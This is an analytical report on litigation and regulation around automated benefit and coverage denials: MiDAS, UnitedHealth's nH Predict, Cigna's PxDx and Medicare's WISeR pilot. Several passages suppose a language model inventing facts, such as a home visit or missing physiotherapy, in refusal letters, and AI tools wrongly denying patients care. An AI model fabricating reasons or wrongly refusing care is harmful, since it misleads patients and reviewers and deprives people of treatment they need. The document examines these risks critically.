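After the parties exchanged evidence, the trial judge refused to let the case continue as a class action, which left four claimants and two supervisors. None of the four had lost benefits they were still receiving. The agency had taken their money or refused new benefits months or years after sending notices that they could have appealed. In 2023 the Sixth Circuit held that the supervisors were immune because no earlier case clearly prohibited this. The judges agreed that MiDAS was "difficult to defend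 as a matter of policy" but said they would have ruled the same way if staff had done all the work by hand. Judge Batchelder dissented, arguing that the harm was done when the agency declared people guilty and that a jury should have decided whether the supervisors were responsible.

The contractors could not use that immunity. FAST Enterprises had built most of MiDAS, and CSG Government Solutions had advised the agency and managed the project. Both argued that the agency had made the decisions. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, Judge David Lawson of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to dismiss the claims against them. He reasoned that a company can be liable for a client's wrongful act if that act was a foreseeable result of the company's own work.

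The evidence came from contracts and project documents. CSG had helped write the specification, which required a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention" and decide cases when people did not reply. CSG recommended prorating earnings when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures. It also advised the agency to make clear on the questionnaire that the inquiry was about fraud. The agency ignored this advice, but having given it would have helped CSG before a jury.

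FAST's position was stronger, since it may have had little say over policy. But it had agreed to develop the letter templates, and its contract required the templates to meet certain legal standards. FAST also argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith and that no law prohibited automatic decisions at the time. Lawson pointed out that Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims, and a computer program is not a representative.

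The contractors settled in January 2024 and the claimants dropped the suit (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*), so Lawson's ruling shows that a claim against a vendor over a benefit decision can get as far as a jury, but not that it would win. The ruling also depended on the vendors' close involvement in designing the process. A company that only sells access to a general-purpose language model would be further removed from the harm.

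### The evidence that led to payment

Governments paid most of the money in both Australia and Michigan, and claimants needed different evidence for different kinds of payment. Refunds were the easiest to justify because, once it was clear that an income average or an unanswered form did not prove a debt, the agencies could identify the affected debts from their own files.

In Australia, the additional A$475 million in compensation, on top of refunds, followed evidence of what officials had known. That evidence emerged only because a new government set up an inquiry with the power to demand it. Michigan's claimants had to show when the agency had taken their money and that it had not given them a proper chance to respond, but they did not have to prove what officials had known. A mediator used the agency's records to work out how many people it had affected and how much it had seized. This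 made the state's liability simpler to establish, but arguments over deadlines and the right to damages still took up most of the eight years.

Both schemes also applied the same rule to everybody, so lawyers could attack thousands of debts with one argument. Reasons written by a language model may be harder to challenge in this way. If one letter contains an invented home visit and another an invented job description, each recipient has a different error to prove. The federal judge in Michigan refused a class action partly because the claims depended so much on individual facts. Claimants would do better to challenge something they have in common, such as an agency's practice of sending out drafts that nobody had checked against the file.

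## UnitedHealth and Cigna: suing an insurer over automated denials

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023, members of UnitedHealth's plans allege that the insurer let a program called nH Predict decide when to stop paying for nursing care, a practice they say affected them all. UnitedHealth denies this, and no court has ruled on who is right. Because UnitedHealth is a private insurer, its members have to rely on what their plans promised rather than on constitutional rights.

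The plans are part of Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide coverage under Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people over 65. The dispute is about post-acute care, the nursing and therapy that patients need after a hospital stay.

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth paid for his stay in a nursing facility from 1 to 20 July and then stopped, writing that more days there were "not medically necessary". According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), he had been in physical therapy for only two and a half weeks, and his therapist's notes recorded "Paralysis/Weakness". His appeals failed, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. UnitedHealth Group's *Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2025) denies that the company failed to review his records. If the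 plaintiffs are right, the letter did not give the real reason, which was that a program had predicted he should be ready to leave by then.

### Two accounts of nH Predict

The plaintiffs say that nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients in a database of six million, then predicts how long the patient will need care and when they should be discharged. The plaintiffs allege that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that runs the program, aimed to keep nursing stays within 1% of the predicted days and disciplined or dismissed staff who deviated. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so such a target would make sense only as an average over many patients. They take much of this from investigations by the health news outlet STAT, and UnitedHealth denies it.

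UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning aid that estimates a patient's length of stay, likely progress and need for help afterwards, so that staff can arrange home care or order equipment in time. According to UnitedHealth, about 2,000 care coordinators, who are licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. UnitedHealth also says that coordinators stopped using the program for prior authorization, the insurer's advance approval of treatment, in May 2023.

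A year earlier, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) had recorded that UnitedHealth denied "any use of nH Predict". The judge may have meant any use in deciding coverage, because the later filing describes several other uses.

One of these uses makes the two accounts easier to reconcile. UnitedHealth acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the date for reviewing whether a patient still needs the facility. If the program predicts a stay of 16 days, the coordinator might schedule a review for day 14, collect the notes and send them to a physician, who refuses further coverage. The physician makes that decision, but perhaps nobody would have reviewed the case on day 14 if the program had predicted 30 days.

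The prediction's influence on the refusal would then depend on whether the physician saw it, how carefully the physician read the notes, and what happened to coordinators whose patients stayed longer. Patients cannot find this out from a letter. Glennette Kell, another plaintiff, could not walk when UnitedHealth stopped paying for her nursing care. She says that she asked after each refusal which doctor had made the decision, and that the company would not tell her.

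### Why only the contract claims survived

Medicare normally requires members to finish its own series of appeals before they sue, and none of the plaintiffs had done so. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excused them from this requirement. The plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got close to the final stage. If so, almost nobody could finish the appeals. Patients who waited also had to pay for care themselves or go without it, and some died.

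Tunheim then dismissed five of the seven claims because of preemption, the principle that federal law displaces state law. In 2003 Congress provided that the federal standards for Medicare Advantage replace all state law on these plans, except laws on licensing and solvency. To decide the claim for insurance bad faith, Tunheim would have had to judge whether it was reasonable to refuse the care and to use nH Predict, but federal rules already govern what the plans must cover and how they must make those decisions. He dismissed the unjust enrichment claim and the claims under Oregon, Minnesota and California law for similar reasons.

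The contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents told members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on the care they receive. A court only has to compare the documents with what the company did to decide whether it kept that promise. The plaintiffs can therefore sue for breach of contract and of the implied covenant of good faith, an unwritten duty not to deprive the other party of what the contract was meant to provide. Tunheim later confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of the plan documents' terms.

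Patients can therefore sue over whether a physician or a program refused their care, but not over whether the refusal was medically right. If a physician refuses care after misreading a chart, the patient has only Medicare's appeals. UnitedHealth may have broken its promise even when a program refuses care that a patient does not need, though the patient would struggle to prove a loss.

The promise is also loosely worded. "Clinical Services Staff" presumably includes the coordinators, and the promise does not rule out software or specify how closely anyone must read the file. UnitedHealth could argue that a physician who glanced at a case and followed the prediction still made the decision. The plaintiffs could reply with the good-faith claim, because a promise that clinicians will decide means little if they only sign. UnitedHealth could also reword future plan documents to mention AI, which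 would weaken members' contract claims, but no wording could override a law that requires a clinician's review.

### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

UnitedHealth wanted to address first whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases, and to seek judgment on that question before producing anything else. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused. She ruled on seven groups of requests in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), dated 9 March.

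| Subject | What UnitedHealth must produce | What Elkins refused |
|---|---|---|
| Policies on post-acute claims | Policies and training for skilled nursing facilities since 2017; documents analysing or discussing nH Predict | Policies for rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, where UnitedHealth does not use it; documents on compliance with accepted medical standards |
| Development of nH Predict | Its design, goals, expected benefits and use; the names of the people who developed it | Data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
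| Purchase of naviHealth | Documents on post-acute claims and projected savings | The companies' general value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Government inquiries into nH Predict or other AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations into other algorithms or AI tools |
| Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline of post-acute coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth staff |
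| Oversight | Records of the company's AI Review Board on nH Predict; its members' names | Nothing |
| People who ended coverage | Names and contact details of those involved in the cases of 300 potential class members; everyone who trained staff to use nH Predict | Names for the whole class, which could run to thousands |

UnitedHealth had objected to producing anything from before July 2019, when it began using nH Predict. Elkins ordered records from 2017 onward so that the plaintiffs could compare the company's practices before and after it adopted the tool. The records on incentives may matter most, because they could confirm or disprove the alleged 1% target. The plaintiffs can also try to question the physicians and coordinators in the 300 cases about what information they had.

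Losing the source code does limited harm to the plaintiffs' case because UnitedHealth promised that clinicians would make the decisions, not that its predictions would be accurate. But without the program's data and rules, outside experts will struggle to measure how often the predictions are wrong.

### Overpaid premiums and a distant trial

*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) presents two theories of what UnitedHealth should compensate. One is that members overpaid, because they paid for insurance in which clinicians made the decisions and received something worth less. The alternative is compensation for the breaches themselves. Overpayment suits a class action because all members would have suffered the same kind of loss, whereas their nursing bills differ widely.

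UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) points out that many members pay no premium. The company also relies on the filed-rate doctrine, which bars common-law claims that challenge prices a regulator has approved. Medicare's administrators approve the plans' rates every year. If the doctrine applies, it could defeat the overpayment theory, but it seems less likely to prevent a family from recovering what it paid a nursing home.

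On 1 September, Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add this defence, gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, and told both sides to propose other new dates (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, had given the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to proceed as a class action and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Both dates may have changed. As of August, nobody had yet questioned a witness under oath about the facts.

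### Does nH Predict have a 90% error rate?

In September 2026 a "BREAKING" post about the lawsuit circulated online, claiming that UnitedHealth was denying care with an AI that had a 90% error rate. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) pointed out that the case was nearly three years old. The 90% figure also warrants caution.

The plaintiffs allege that appeals reverse more than 90% of refusals, and they call this the program's error rate. They allege this "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something their clients believe but cannot yet prove. UnitedHealth Group denies the allegation and adds that the figure seems to relate to Medicare Advantage plans across the market.

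Even an accurate reversal rate would be weak evidence about the refusals that nobody appealed. The plaintiffs say that people appeal about 0.2% of refusals. At that rate, 10,000 refusals lead to 20 appeals, and a 90% reversal rate means that 18 succeed. If every appeal reaches the right result, 18 of the appealed refusals were wrong and 2 were right, but the other 9,980 could all be right or all be wrong. The total number of wrong refusals could therefore be anywhere from 18 to 9,998, an error rate of 0.18% to 99.98%.

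The 0.2% figure is itself doubtful because it comes from a study by KFF, a health policy research organisation, of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, not Medicare Advantage plans. In Medicare Advantage in 2022, according to KFF, people appealed about 10% of refused prior authorization requests, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. If 10% of refusals were appealed and 80% of those appeals succeeded, between 800 and 9,800 of every 10,000 refusals would be wrong. That range is narrower but still too wide to support any claim about a typical refusal.

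Including the missing cases could raise or lower the estimate. People with strong evidence may be more likely to appeal, so the refusals nobody appealed would contain fewer errors. But the patients who most need nursing care may also be the least able to appeal, which would leave more errors among those refusals.

Some reversals may not reflect errors. The plaintiffs themselves allege that UnitedHealth usually gives up or pays when a case reaches a judge, to avoid a ruling on its methods. If it does, those reversals are not evidence that the patients needed the care. A wrong refusal also wouldn't necessarily mean that the prediction was wrong, because a physician could misuse a good estimate.

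The named plaintiffs had mixed results on appeal. An independent reviewer restored Kell's coverage in September 2023, then rejected her next appeal two weeks later. Carol Clemens lost her appeal in December 2023, when by her account she could not eat solid food or walk without help. She fell at home a few days after leaving the facility. Reviewers can also make mistakes, but these cases do not suggest that nine out of ten appeals succeed.

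Independent clinicians could establish how often refusals are wrong by reviewing a random sample, including ones that nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would give the share to within about five percentage points. Michigan's review of its fraud findings, which covered unappealed cases, was more informative than any appeal rate.

### Where "sixteen times" comes from

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that in 2022 Humana, another large insurer, refused requests for post-acute care at more than 16 times its overall refusal rate. This finding is the source of a second often-repeated figure, that AI makes denials 16 times more common. But it compares one type of care with all types in a single year, not refusals before and after AI. A nursing stay costs far more than most things that need approval, so an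 insurer might examine it more strictly with or without software.

The report found that UnitedHealth denied 10.9% of prior authorization requests for post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities was about nine times as high in 2022 as in 2019. Magistrate Judge Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota cited the doubling of the post-acute rate when she ordered UnitedHealth to produce older documents.

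The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, and the steepest rise was in the kind of facility where UnitedHealth uses nH Predict. But naviHealth brought its own staff and review procedures along with the program, and the pandemic disrupted hospital care and insurers' approval rules. UnitedHealth maintains that its medical directors never relied on nH Predict to refuse prior authorization. The records that Elkins ordered could help distinguish between these explanations, particularly if they show what changed in the nursing facilities in 2019.

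### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), checks whether the diagnosis on a bill is one for which Cigna accepts the test or treatment; it does not make predictions. If the diagnosis doesn't match, the claim joins a batch of refusals for a medical director to sign. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reported that the company's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

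That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim. Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool without AI, which it uses to speed up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said that the check takes place after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care. The timing does distinguish PxDx from *Lokken*, where patients had to leave a facility or start paying, but a patient who receives an unexpected bill may still avoid the next test.

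Diagnosis codes often leave out why a doctor ordered a test, so a doctor who opened the file might find grounds for an exception to the rule. Suzanne Kisting-Leung says that Cigna refused to pay for an ultrasound her doctor ordered because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer. She and others sued in a California federal court on 24 July 2023, according to *declaratory and injunctive relief enjoining claim handling practices*, part of Georgetown Law's tracker of health lawsuits. Cigna said at the time that it could not confirm that PxDx had handled the plaintiffs' claims. Patients cannot tell from a refusal whether PxDx handled their claim, because the refusal would look the same if a doctor had spent ten minutes on it.

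Most private health coverage in the United States comes through employers, and the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) governs it. ERISA displaces most state-law claims about employer plans, much as Medicare law did in *Lokken*, but it lets members sue for benefits that the plan owes them. They can also seek court orders and some other remedies when a fiduciary, who must run the plan in the members' interest, breaches that duty. When a plan gives the insurer discretion to interpret its terms, a court usually intervenes only if the insurer has abused that discretion.

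In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed part of the California case but let the main ERISA claims continue. The plans assigned decisions on medical necessity to a medical director, and Drozd found the allegations sufficient to support a claim that Cigna abused its discretion by interpreting that language to allow PxDx. He did not decide whether the allegations were true.

The case against Cigna may be harder to win than *Lokken* in one respect, because nobody disputes that a doctor approved each batch, so the plaintiffs have to persuade the court that signing a batch is not deciding a claim. It is easier in another, because the time records are already evidence of how little review took place, while UnitedHealth's members still have to find out what its physicians did.

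### The Labor Department's case against UMR

The US Department of Labor, which enforces ERISA, can also sue over denied claims, so members do not always have to. In 2023 it sued UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes claims for employers who pay their workers' medical costs themselves. The department alleged that UMR had refused emergency-room claims based only on diagnosis codes, and claims for urine drug tests without considering whether the tests were medically necessary.

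The plans' standard for emergency care was whether a sensible person without medical training would have thought the symptoms an emergency. A diagnosis code does not show whether that standard was met, because a man with chest pain may turn out to have indigestion but could not have known that at home. UMR settled for about $20 million. The department had to show that UMR had not considered the plans' standard, but it did not have to show that an AI system had made the decisions.

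A regulator can obtain an insurer's claims data before any patient suspects a pattern, and it does not need a court's permission to represent a class. But it can decline to pursue a case, and a settlement does not set a precedent patients can rely on.

### An invented home visit in a health plan

The legal options of the man with the spinal injury, whose refusal letter described a visit that never took place, would depend on his type of plan. In an employer plan, he could argue under ERISA that the insurer had no evidence for its finding. The insurer must give specific reasons for a refusal and a full and fair review on appeal, and must consult a health professional during that review if the case turns on medical judgment. A court could order the plan to pay for his care or reconsider his claim, but it generally could not award punitive damages or compensate him for injuries he suffered while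 he waited.

In a Medicare Advantage plan, the imaginary visit would be a good ground for an appeal to an independent reviewer. To sue for breach of contract on the *Lokken* theory, the patient would have to show that the program had made the decision in place of a clinician. If a physician had honestly refused the care and a language model had added the visit while drafting the letter, UnitedHealth would have kept its promise about who decides, even though the letter gave a false reason.

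## WISeR: private AI reviewers in traditional Medicare

People in traditional Medicare, where the federal government pays doctors and hospitals directly, rarely needed approval before treatment until January 2026. That month the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. In six states, private technology companies now use AI to review doctors' requests, and they earn money when a request does not lead to a paid claim. Cohere Health reviews requests in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona. The pilot is due to run through 2031.

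WISeR applies to 13 services, according to Tahir (2026) in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. They include epidural injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis and, in some states, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS chose services that it considers prone to fraud or overuse and sometimes harmful to patients who do not need them. It excluded emergency care, inpatient-only procedures and services that would be dangerous to delay. In April it postponed WISeR review of deep brain stimulation and a spinal decompression procedure to allow more time for preparation, according to the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026).

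CMS argues that paying for each service, as traditional Medicare does, rewards doctors for doing more than patients need. *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), the CMS notice that announced the pilot, also cites the agency's research on Medicare Advantage insurers, some of which reported almost instant approvals where the criteria were very clear. This suggests that software can speed up easy approvals, but not that it helps reviewers refuse the right requests.

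### From request to appeal

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) describes the procedure. Suppose a doctor in Ohio wants to give a woman an epidural injection. The doctor can send her records to Innovaccer directly or through the Medicare administrative contractor, a private insurer that processes Medicare claims for the region. The doctor can instead treat her first, but the contractor then suspends the claim until Innovaccer reviews it.

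Innovaccer checks details such as the patient's Medicare number, then its software and clinicians compare her records with Medicare's coverage rules. Approvals don't need human review, and CMS wants them automated wherever possible. Before Innovaccer refuses the injection, a clinician must review the request and confirm that it does not meet the rules. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health.

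If Innovaccer refuses a request, it sends a letter to the doctor and a copy to the patient. The letter must contain a "detailed explanation" and tell the doctor how to resubmit the request and speak to one of the vendor's clinicians. CMS supplies a template or approves the vendor's own. CMS's list of required contents does not include the clinician's name or a statement of whether software drafted the explanation. Kémy Adé's Canadian refusal letter did include a disclaimer about generative AI.

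The doctor can resubmit as often as necessary. If the letter wrongly states that the patient has never tried physiotherapy, the doctor can point to the page in the patient's records that shows otherwise and should have a new answer within three days. Resubmitting is much faster than any court, but it works only if the letter is specific enough to reveal the mistake.

An appeal is harder to obtain. The patient can appeal only the denial of a claim, not the refusal of a request, so the doctor must first warn her in writing that Medicare may not pay, then give the injection and bill Medicare for it. The contractor then denies the claim, and the patient can use Medicare's ordinary appeals process. A patient who cannot risk having to pay the bill cannot appeal and depends on her doctor to resubmit the request.

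### What is known about the software

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. It had asked for the vendors' contracts and any tests of their technology for accuracy, bias or hallucinations. EFF's list of the main records it has received so far includes contracts, audit rules, status reports and the applications of 66 companies, but no test for fabrication. CMS has not finished releasing records, so such tests may still exist. Published accounts also do not make clear whether any vendor uses a language model to write the explanations in its letters.

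One vendor, Innovaccer, told CMS about a month before the launch that it would start with software that lacked some functions and that it had not fully tested. It planned to approve every request automatically until the software was complete. This would have protected patients from false reasons for refusal but defeated the purpose of the pilot.

CMS audits the vendors' decisions for consistency with Medicare's coverage criteria. Such an audit can catch a wrong refusal, but it could easily miss a false reason for a correct one. For example, a letter might cite an examination that never took place in a case where the patient's records do not support the treatment anyway. To catch that error, an auditor would have to compare the letter with the records sentence by sentence.

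The Medicare Policy Initiative cites a Washington Post report that about 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review. Physicians thus approved about 58% of the requests that did not pass at first. This is some evidence that they were not simply accepting the first result, unlike the DOGE staff who cancelled humanities grants based on ChatGPT's answers.

The meaning of the figures also depends on when the physicians stepped in. If they stepped in before any letter went out, human review worked as CMS intended, but the first stage was a poor guide to which requests to refuse. If they stepped in only after a refusal, more than half of the first refusals were reversed, and patients had to wait in the meantime. Neither percentage shows whether the remaining 16 refusals were right. Approval rates in Medicare Advantage often exceed 90%, but more refusals are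 to be expected in WISeR because it covers services that CMS picked for suspected overuse. The Texas figures also cover only a short period.

### How a refusal earns money

The regional contractors that normally check Medicare claims are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide. WISeR vendors earn nothing for an approval. To calculate the payment for a refusal, CMS starts with the average amount that Medicare recently paid for the service in the area, excluding the patient's share, and subtracts a discount for spending that ordinary claim checks were already preventing in 2025. The vendor gets 25% of what remains, reduced by 5% if its quality score is below 85 out of 100, or by 10% if the score is below 60. The 25% rate comes from CMS's guide, though a Courthouse News report on EFF's lawsuit quoted a share of "as much as 20%".

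Ignoring the discount, if Medicare usually pays US$2,000 for a treatment, for example, the vendor earns US$500 for refusing it, or US$450 if the vendor has the lowest quality score. The vendor earns nothing if it approves the request when the doctor resubmits it or if the patient wins an appeal, and CMS takes back any money it has already paid for the refusal.

A resubmission counts against the vendor only if it comes within 120 days of the first refusal. If a doctor waits five months to resubmit, CMS treats the request as new. The vendor can then approve the treatment and still keep its payment for the first refusal.

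Vendors may also refuse a request because of technical errors in the paperwork. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a summary of the payment rules, describes the payment as being for requests that do not meet Medicare's coverage criteria. But the detailed conditions in CMS's guide rule out payment for a paperwork refusal only when the request lacks certain essential data, such as the patient's Medicare number.

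This formula rewards wrong refusals more when people challenge fewer of them. Suppose a vendor wrongly refuses 100 requests for the US$2,000 treatment. Approving them all would have earned it nothing. By refusing them, it keeps US$45,000 if doctors and patients get 10 of the refusals reversed, and US$5,000 if they get 90 reversed.

The cut for low quality also applies to the vendor's correct refusals, which makes it a stronger deterrent than it first appears. Imagine a vendor that earns US$500,000 from 1,000 correct refusals and has a top quality score. It then adds 200 wrong refusals, and its score falls to the lowest band:

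| Wrong refusals reversed | Refusals that still earn money | Total pay after the 10% cut | Change from US$500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 200 (10%) | 1,180 | US$531,000 | up US$31,000 |
| 100 of 200 (50%) | 1,100 | US$495,000 | down US$5,000 |
| 160 of 200 (80%) | 1,040 | US$468,000 | down US$32,000 |

In this example, the vendor gains from its mistakes if few people challenge them and loses if about half do. If it had made only 100 wrong refusals and 10% had been reversed, the cut would have cost it more than it gained.

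The table leaves out the vendor's costs, which CMS relies on as a further deterrent. A vendor pays for every review, however often a doctor resubmits, and receives at most one payment per patient for a given service. But the vendor has these extra costs only when a doctor resubmits, so this safeguard also depends on people challenging refusals. Few people appeal in Medicare Advantage. Resubmitting a WISeR request is easier than appealing there, because the doctor can just try again. Appealing under WISeR is harder, because the patient must have the treatment first.

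CMS conducts audits whether or not anyone complains, and it can withhold payment from a vendor or remove it from the pilot. For a company hoping for six years of work, the threat of removal may matter more than the payment formula. There is no public evidence that any vendor refused care to increase its pay.

Medicare has paid other contractors a share of the money they save. Recovery auditors, for example, keep part of the past overpayments they recover. But they work after the patient has been treated and Medicare has paid. A WISeR refusal usually comes before the treatment, so a mistake can leave the patient without it.

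### The letters CMS sent to its vendors

EFF published about 1,000 pages of records in September 2026. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced the release of over 800 more on 27 October. The second batch included letters in which CMS confronted four of the six vendors during the first three months. Hanson's Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, describes the letters and the companies' replies.

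| Vendor | What CMS wrote in early 2026 | What the vendor replied |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days | It took "full responsibility" and had fixed most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients, and might not have an adequate process for complaints | It had joined about a month late; the problems were technical and did not affect clinical review; it was meeting deadlines as of 28 February |
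| Virtix Health, Washington | Doctors had complained; some letters were blank or incomplete, and its pattern of denials raised questions | No written reply in the release |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal was still not working after an extended deadline; it had to submit a corrective-action plan or CMS would withhold payments | No written reply in the release |

Zyter's reply is not very reassuring, because a sound clinical decision doesn't help a patient if nobody sends it. Late letters can also weaken the check on vendors' pay, because the 120-day resubmission period starts at the decision, not when the doctor learns of it. A delayed letter therefore leaves less time to challenge a refusal in a way that costs the vendor its payment.

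A blank letter differs from an unsupported justification because it contains no reason that anyone could check. It may be worse in practice, because the doctor has to guess what to send next. A doctor who reads that the records lack evidence of physiotherapy knows what to send, even if the statement is false.

According to EFF, the September records show that two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Another status report shows that one request went unanswered for 83 days. By July, CMS had ordered Virtix to submit a corrective-action plan over missed deadlines, as HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports.

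The 20,000 refusals were not all errors, and they may have involved fewer than 20,000 patients. Some requests may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later, and some doctors may have resubmitted the same request and been refused several times. But Virtix's figure is hard to explain by missing documents alone, because CMS was itself questioning the company's pattern of denials.

The evidence of delay is stronger than the evidence of wrongful refusal. In April the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals, which reported that patients used to have these procedures within about two weeks but now waited four to eight weeks just for approval. Hospitals have an interest in opposing extra paperwork, and a senator critical of the pilot published the results, but CMS's letters and the status reports also describe long waits. Doctors in Ohio wrote in a feedback survey about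 patients crying in pain while waiting for an answer. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, told Tahir that he had spent ten hours on the road for one epidural because he learned only at the clinic that he needed approval.

Patients also told the Seattle Times about wrongful refusals. One had lost a treatment that let him walk without pain, and another needed more than two months to overturn an incorrect denial. These accounts show that errors can do serious harm, but not how common such errors are. As Hanson points out, the letters do not prove that the vendors' failures deprived patients of necessary care, or trace what happened to individual patients.

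CMS responds to critics that WISeR leaves the coverage rules unchanged, so patients lose only treatment that Medicare should never have paid for. Its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* adds that a clinician must review every refusal and that vendors face financial penalties for inappropriate denials. CMS penalised or threatened vendors within weeks of the launch, faster than the authorities acted in Australia or Michigan. But unchanged rules don't protect patients if a vendor misreads the records, and CMS launched the pilot six months after announcing it, despite warnings that this was too soon.

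In *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, KFF expects a modest effect in the first year, partly because relatively few patients use these services. But a planning document from June 2025 discusses adding cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances, for which a delay of several weeks would be much more dangerous.

### GAO's finding and the votes in Congress

In December 2025 four senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress, which can then cancel them through a faster procedure that avoids a Senate filibuster.

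The health department replied that its notice about WISeR was only guidance and that its models are voluntary. GAO rejected both arguments in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (12 May 2026). Vendors had volunteered, but doctors in the six states must either ask for approval first or have a vendor review the bill afterwards.

GAO also found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over these claims from Medicare's regional contractors to the vendors. The contractors still formally approve or deny each claim, but they must follow the vendor's decision. GAO thought that this change, together with the use of AI and how vendors are paid, could affect which claims succeed. It acknowledged that the effects were unclear and that licensed clinicians make the final decision to refuse. GAO was deciding whether CMS had announced a rule and did not assess whether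 the refusals were sound.

The finding let Democrats force a vote on repeal. On 16 July the Senate rejected their attempt by 46 votes to 50, along party lines (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). Opposition was less partisan in the House, where the Republican-led Appropriations Committee approved a ban on federal funding for WISeR in June. *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) attributes the committee's decision to lawmakers' concern about delays. The bill containing the ban stalled, and the temporary spending law Congress passed instead left the pilot running.

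The temporary law was due to expire on 11 December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated 8 December, would extend it to 19 March 2027. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) reported in *Year-end health deal's winners and losers* that Congress had not yet passed the wider funding package that day. The pilot can continue unless a final law bans it. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but a repeal would still need the president's signature.

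### Who answers for a bad letter

Suppose Innovaccer's software does not approve treatment for the woman in Ohio, a clinician confirms the refusal, and the letter wrongly states that she has never had physiotherapy. Innovaccer made the decision and sent the letter, so it is accountable to CMS under its contract. It may lose US$500 or its place in the pilot, but she would receive none of the money.

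She has no contract with Innovaccer. If she sued the company, it would probably argue, as UnitedHealth did, that Medicare law requires her to go through the appeals process first. The Michigan suit against contractors would give her only weak support because it ended in a settlement, although a WISeR vendor, unlike those contractors, makes the decision itself.

The clinician must confirm that the patient's records do not meet the coverage rules, so a clinician who overlooked page 12 is at least partly responsible for the error. But the clinician may have refused the request for a valid reason, and software may then have added the sentence about physiotherapy. The patient could not tell from the letter which had happened. Her doctor could ask to speak to one of Innovaccer's clinicians, who would need a record of the original review to explain someone else's decision.

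If the vendor has decided against coverage and the doctor treats the patient anyway, the Medicare contractor must deny the bill in its own name. In traditional Medicare, the contractor also hears the first appeal, and an independent reviewer hears the second. The first appeal is useful only if the contractor is free at that stage to disagree with the vendor. CMS has promised that the ordinary appeal rules still apply.

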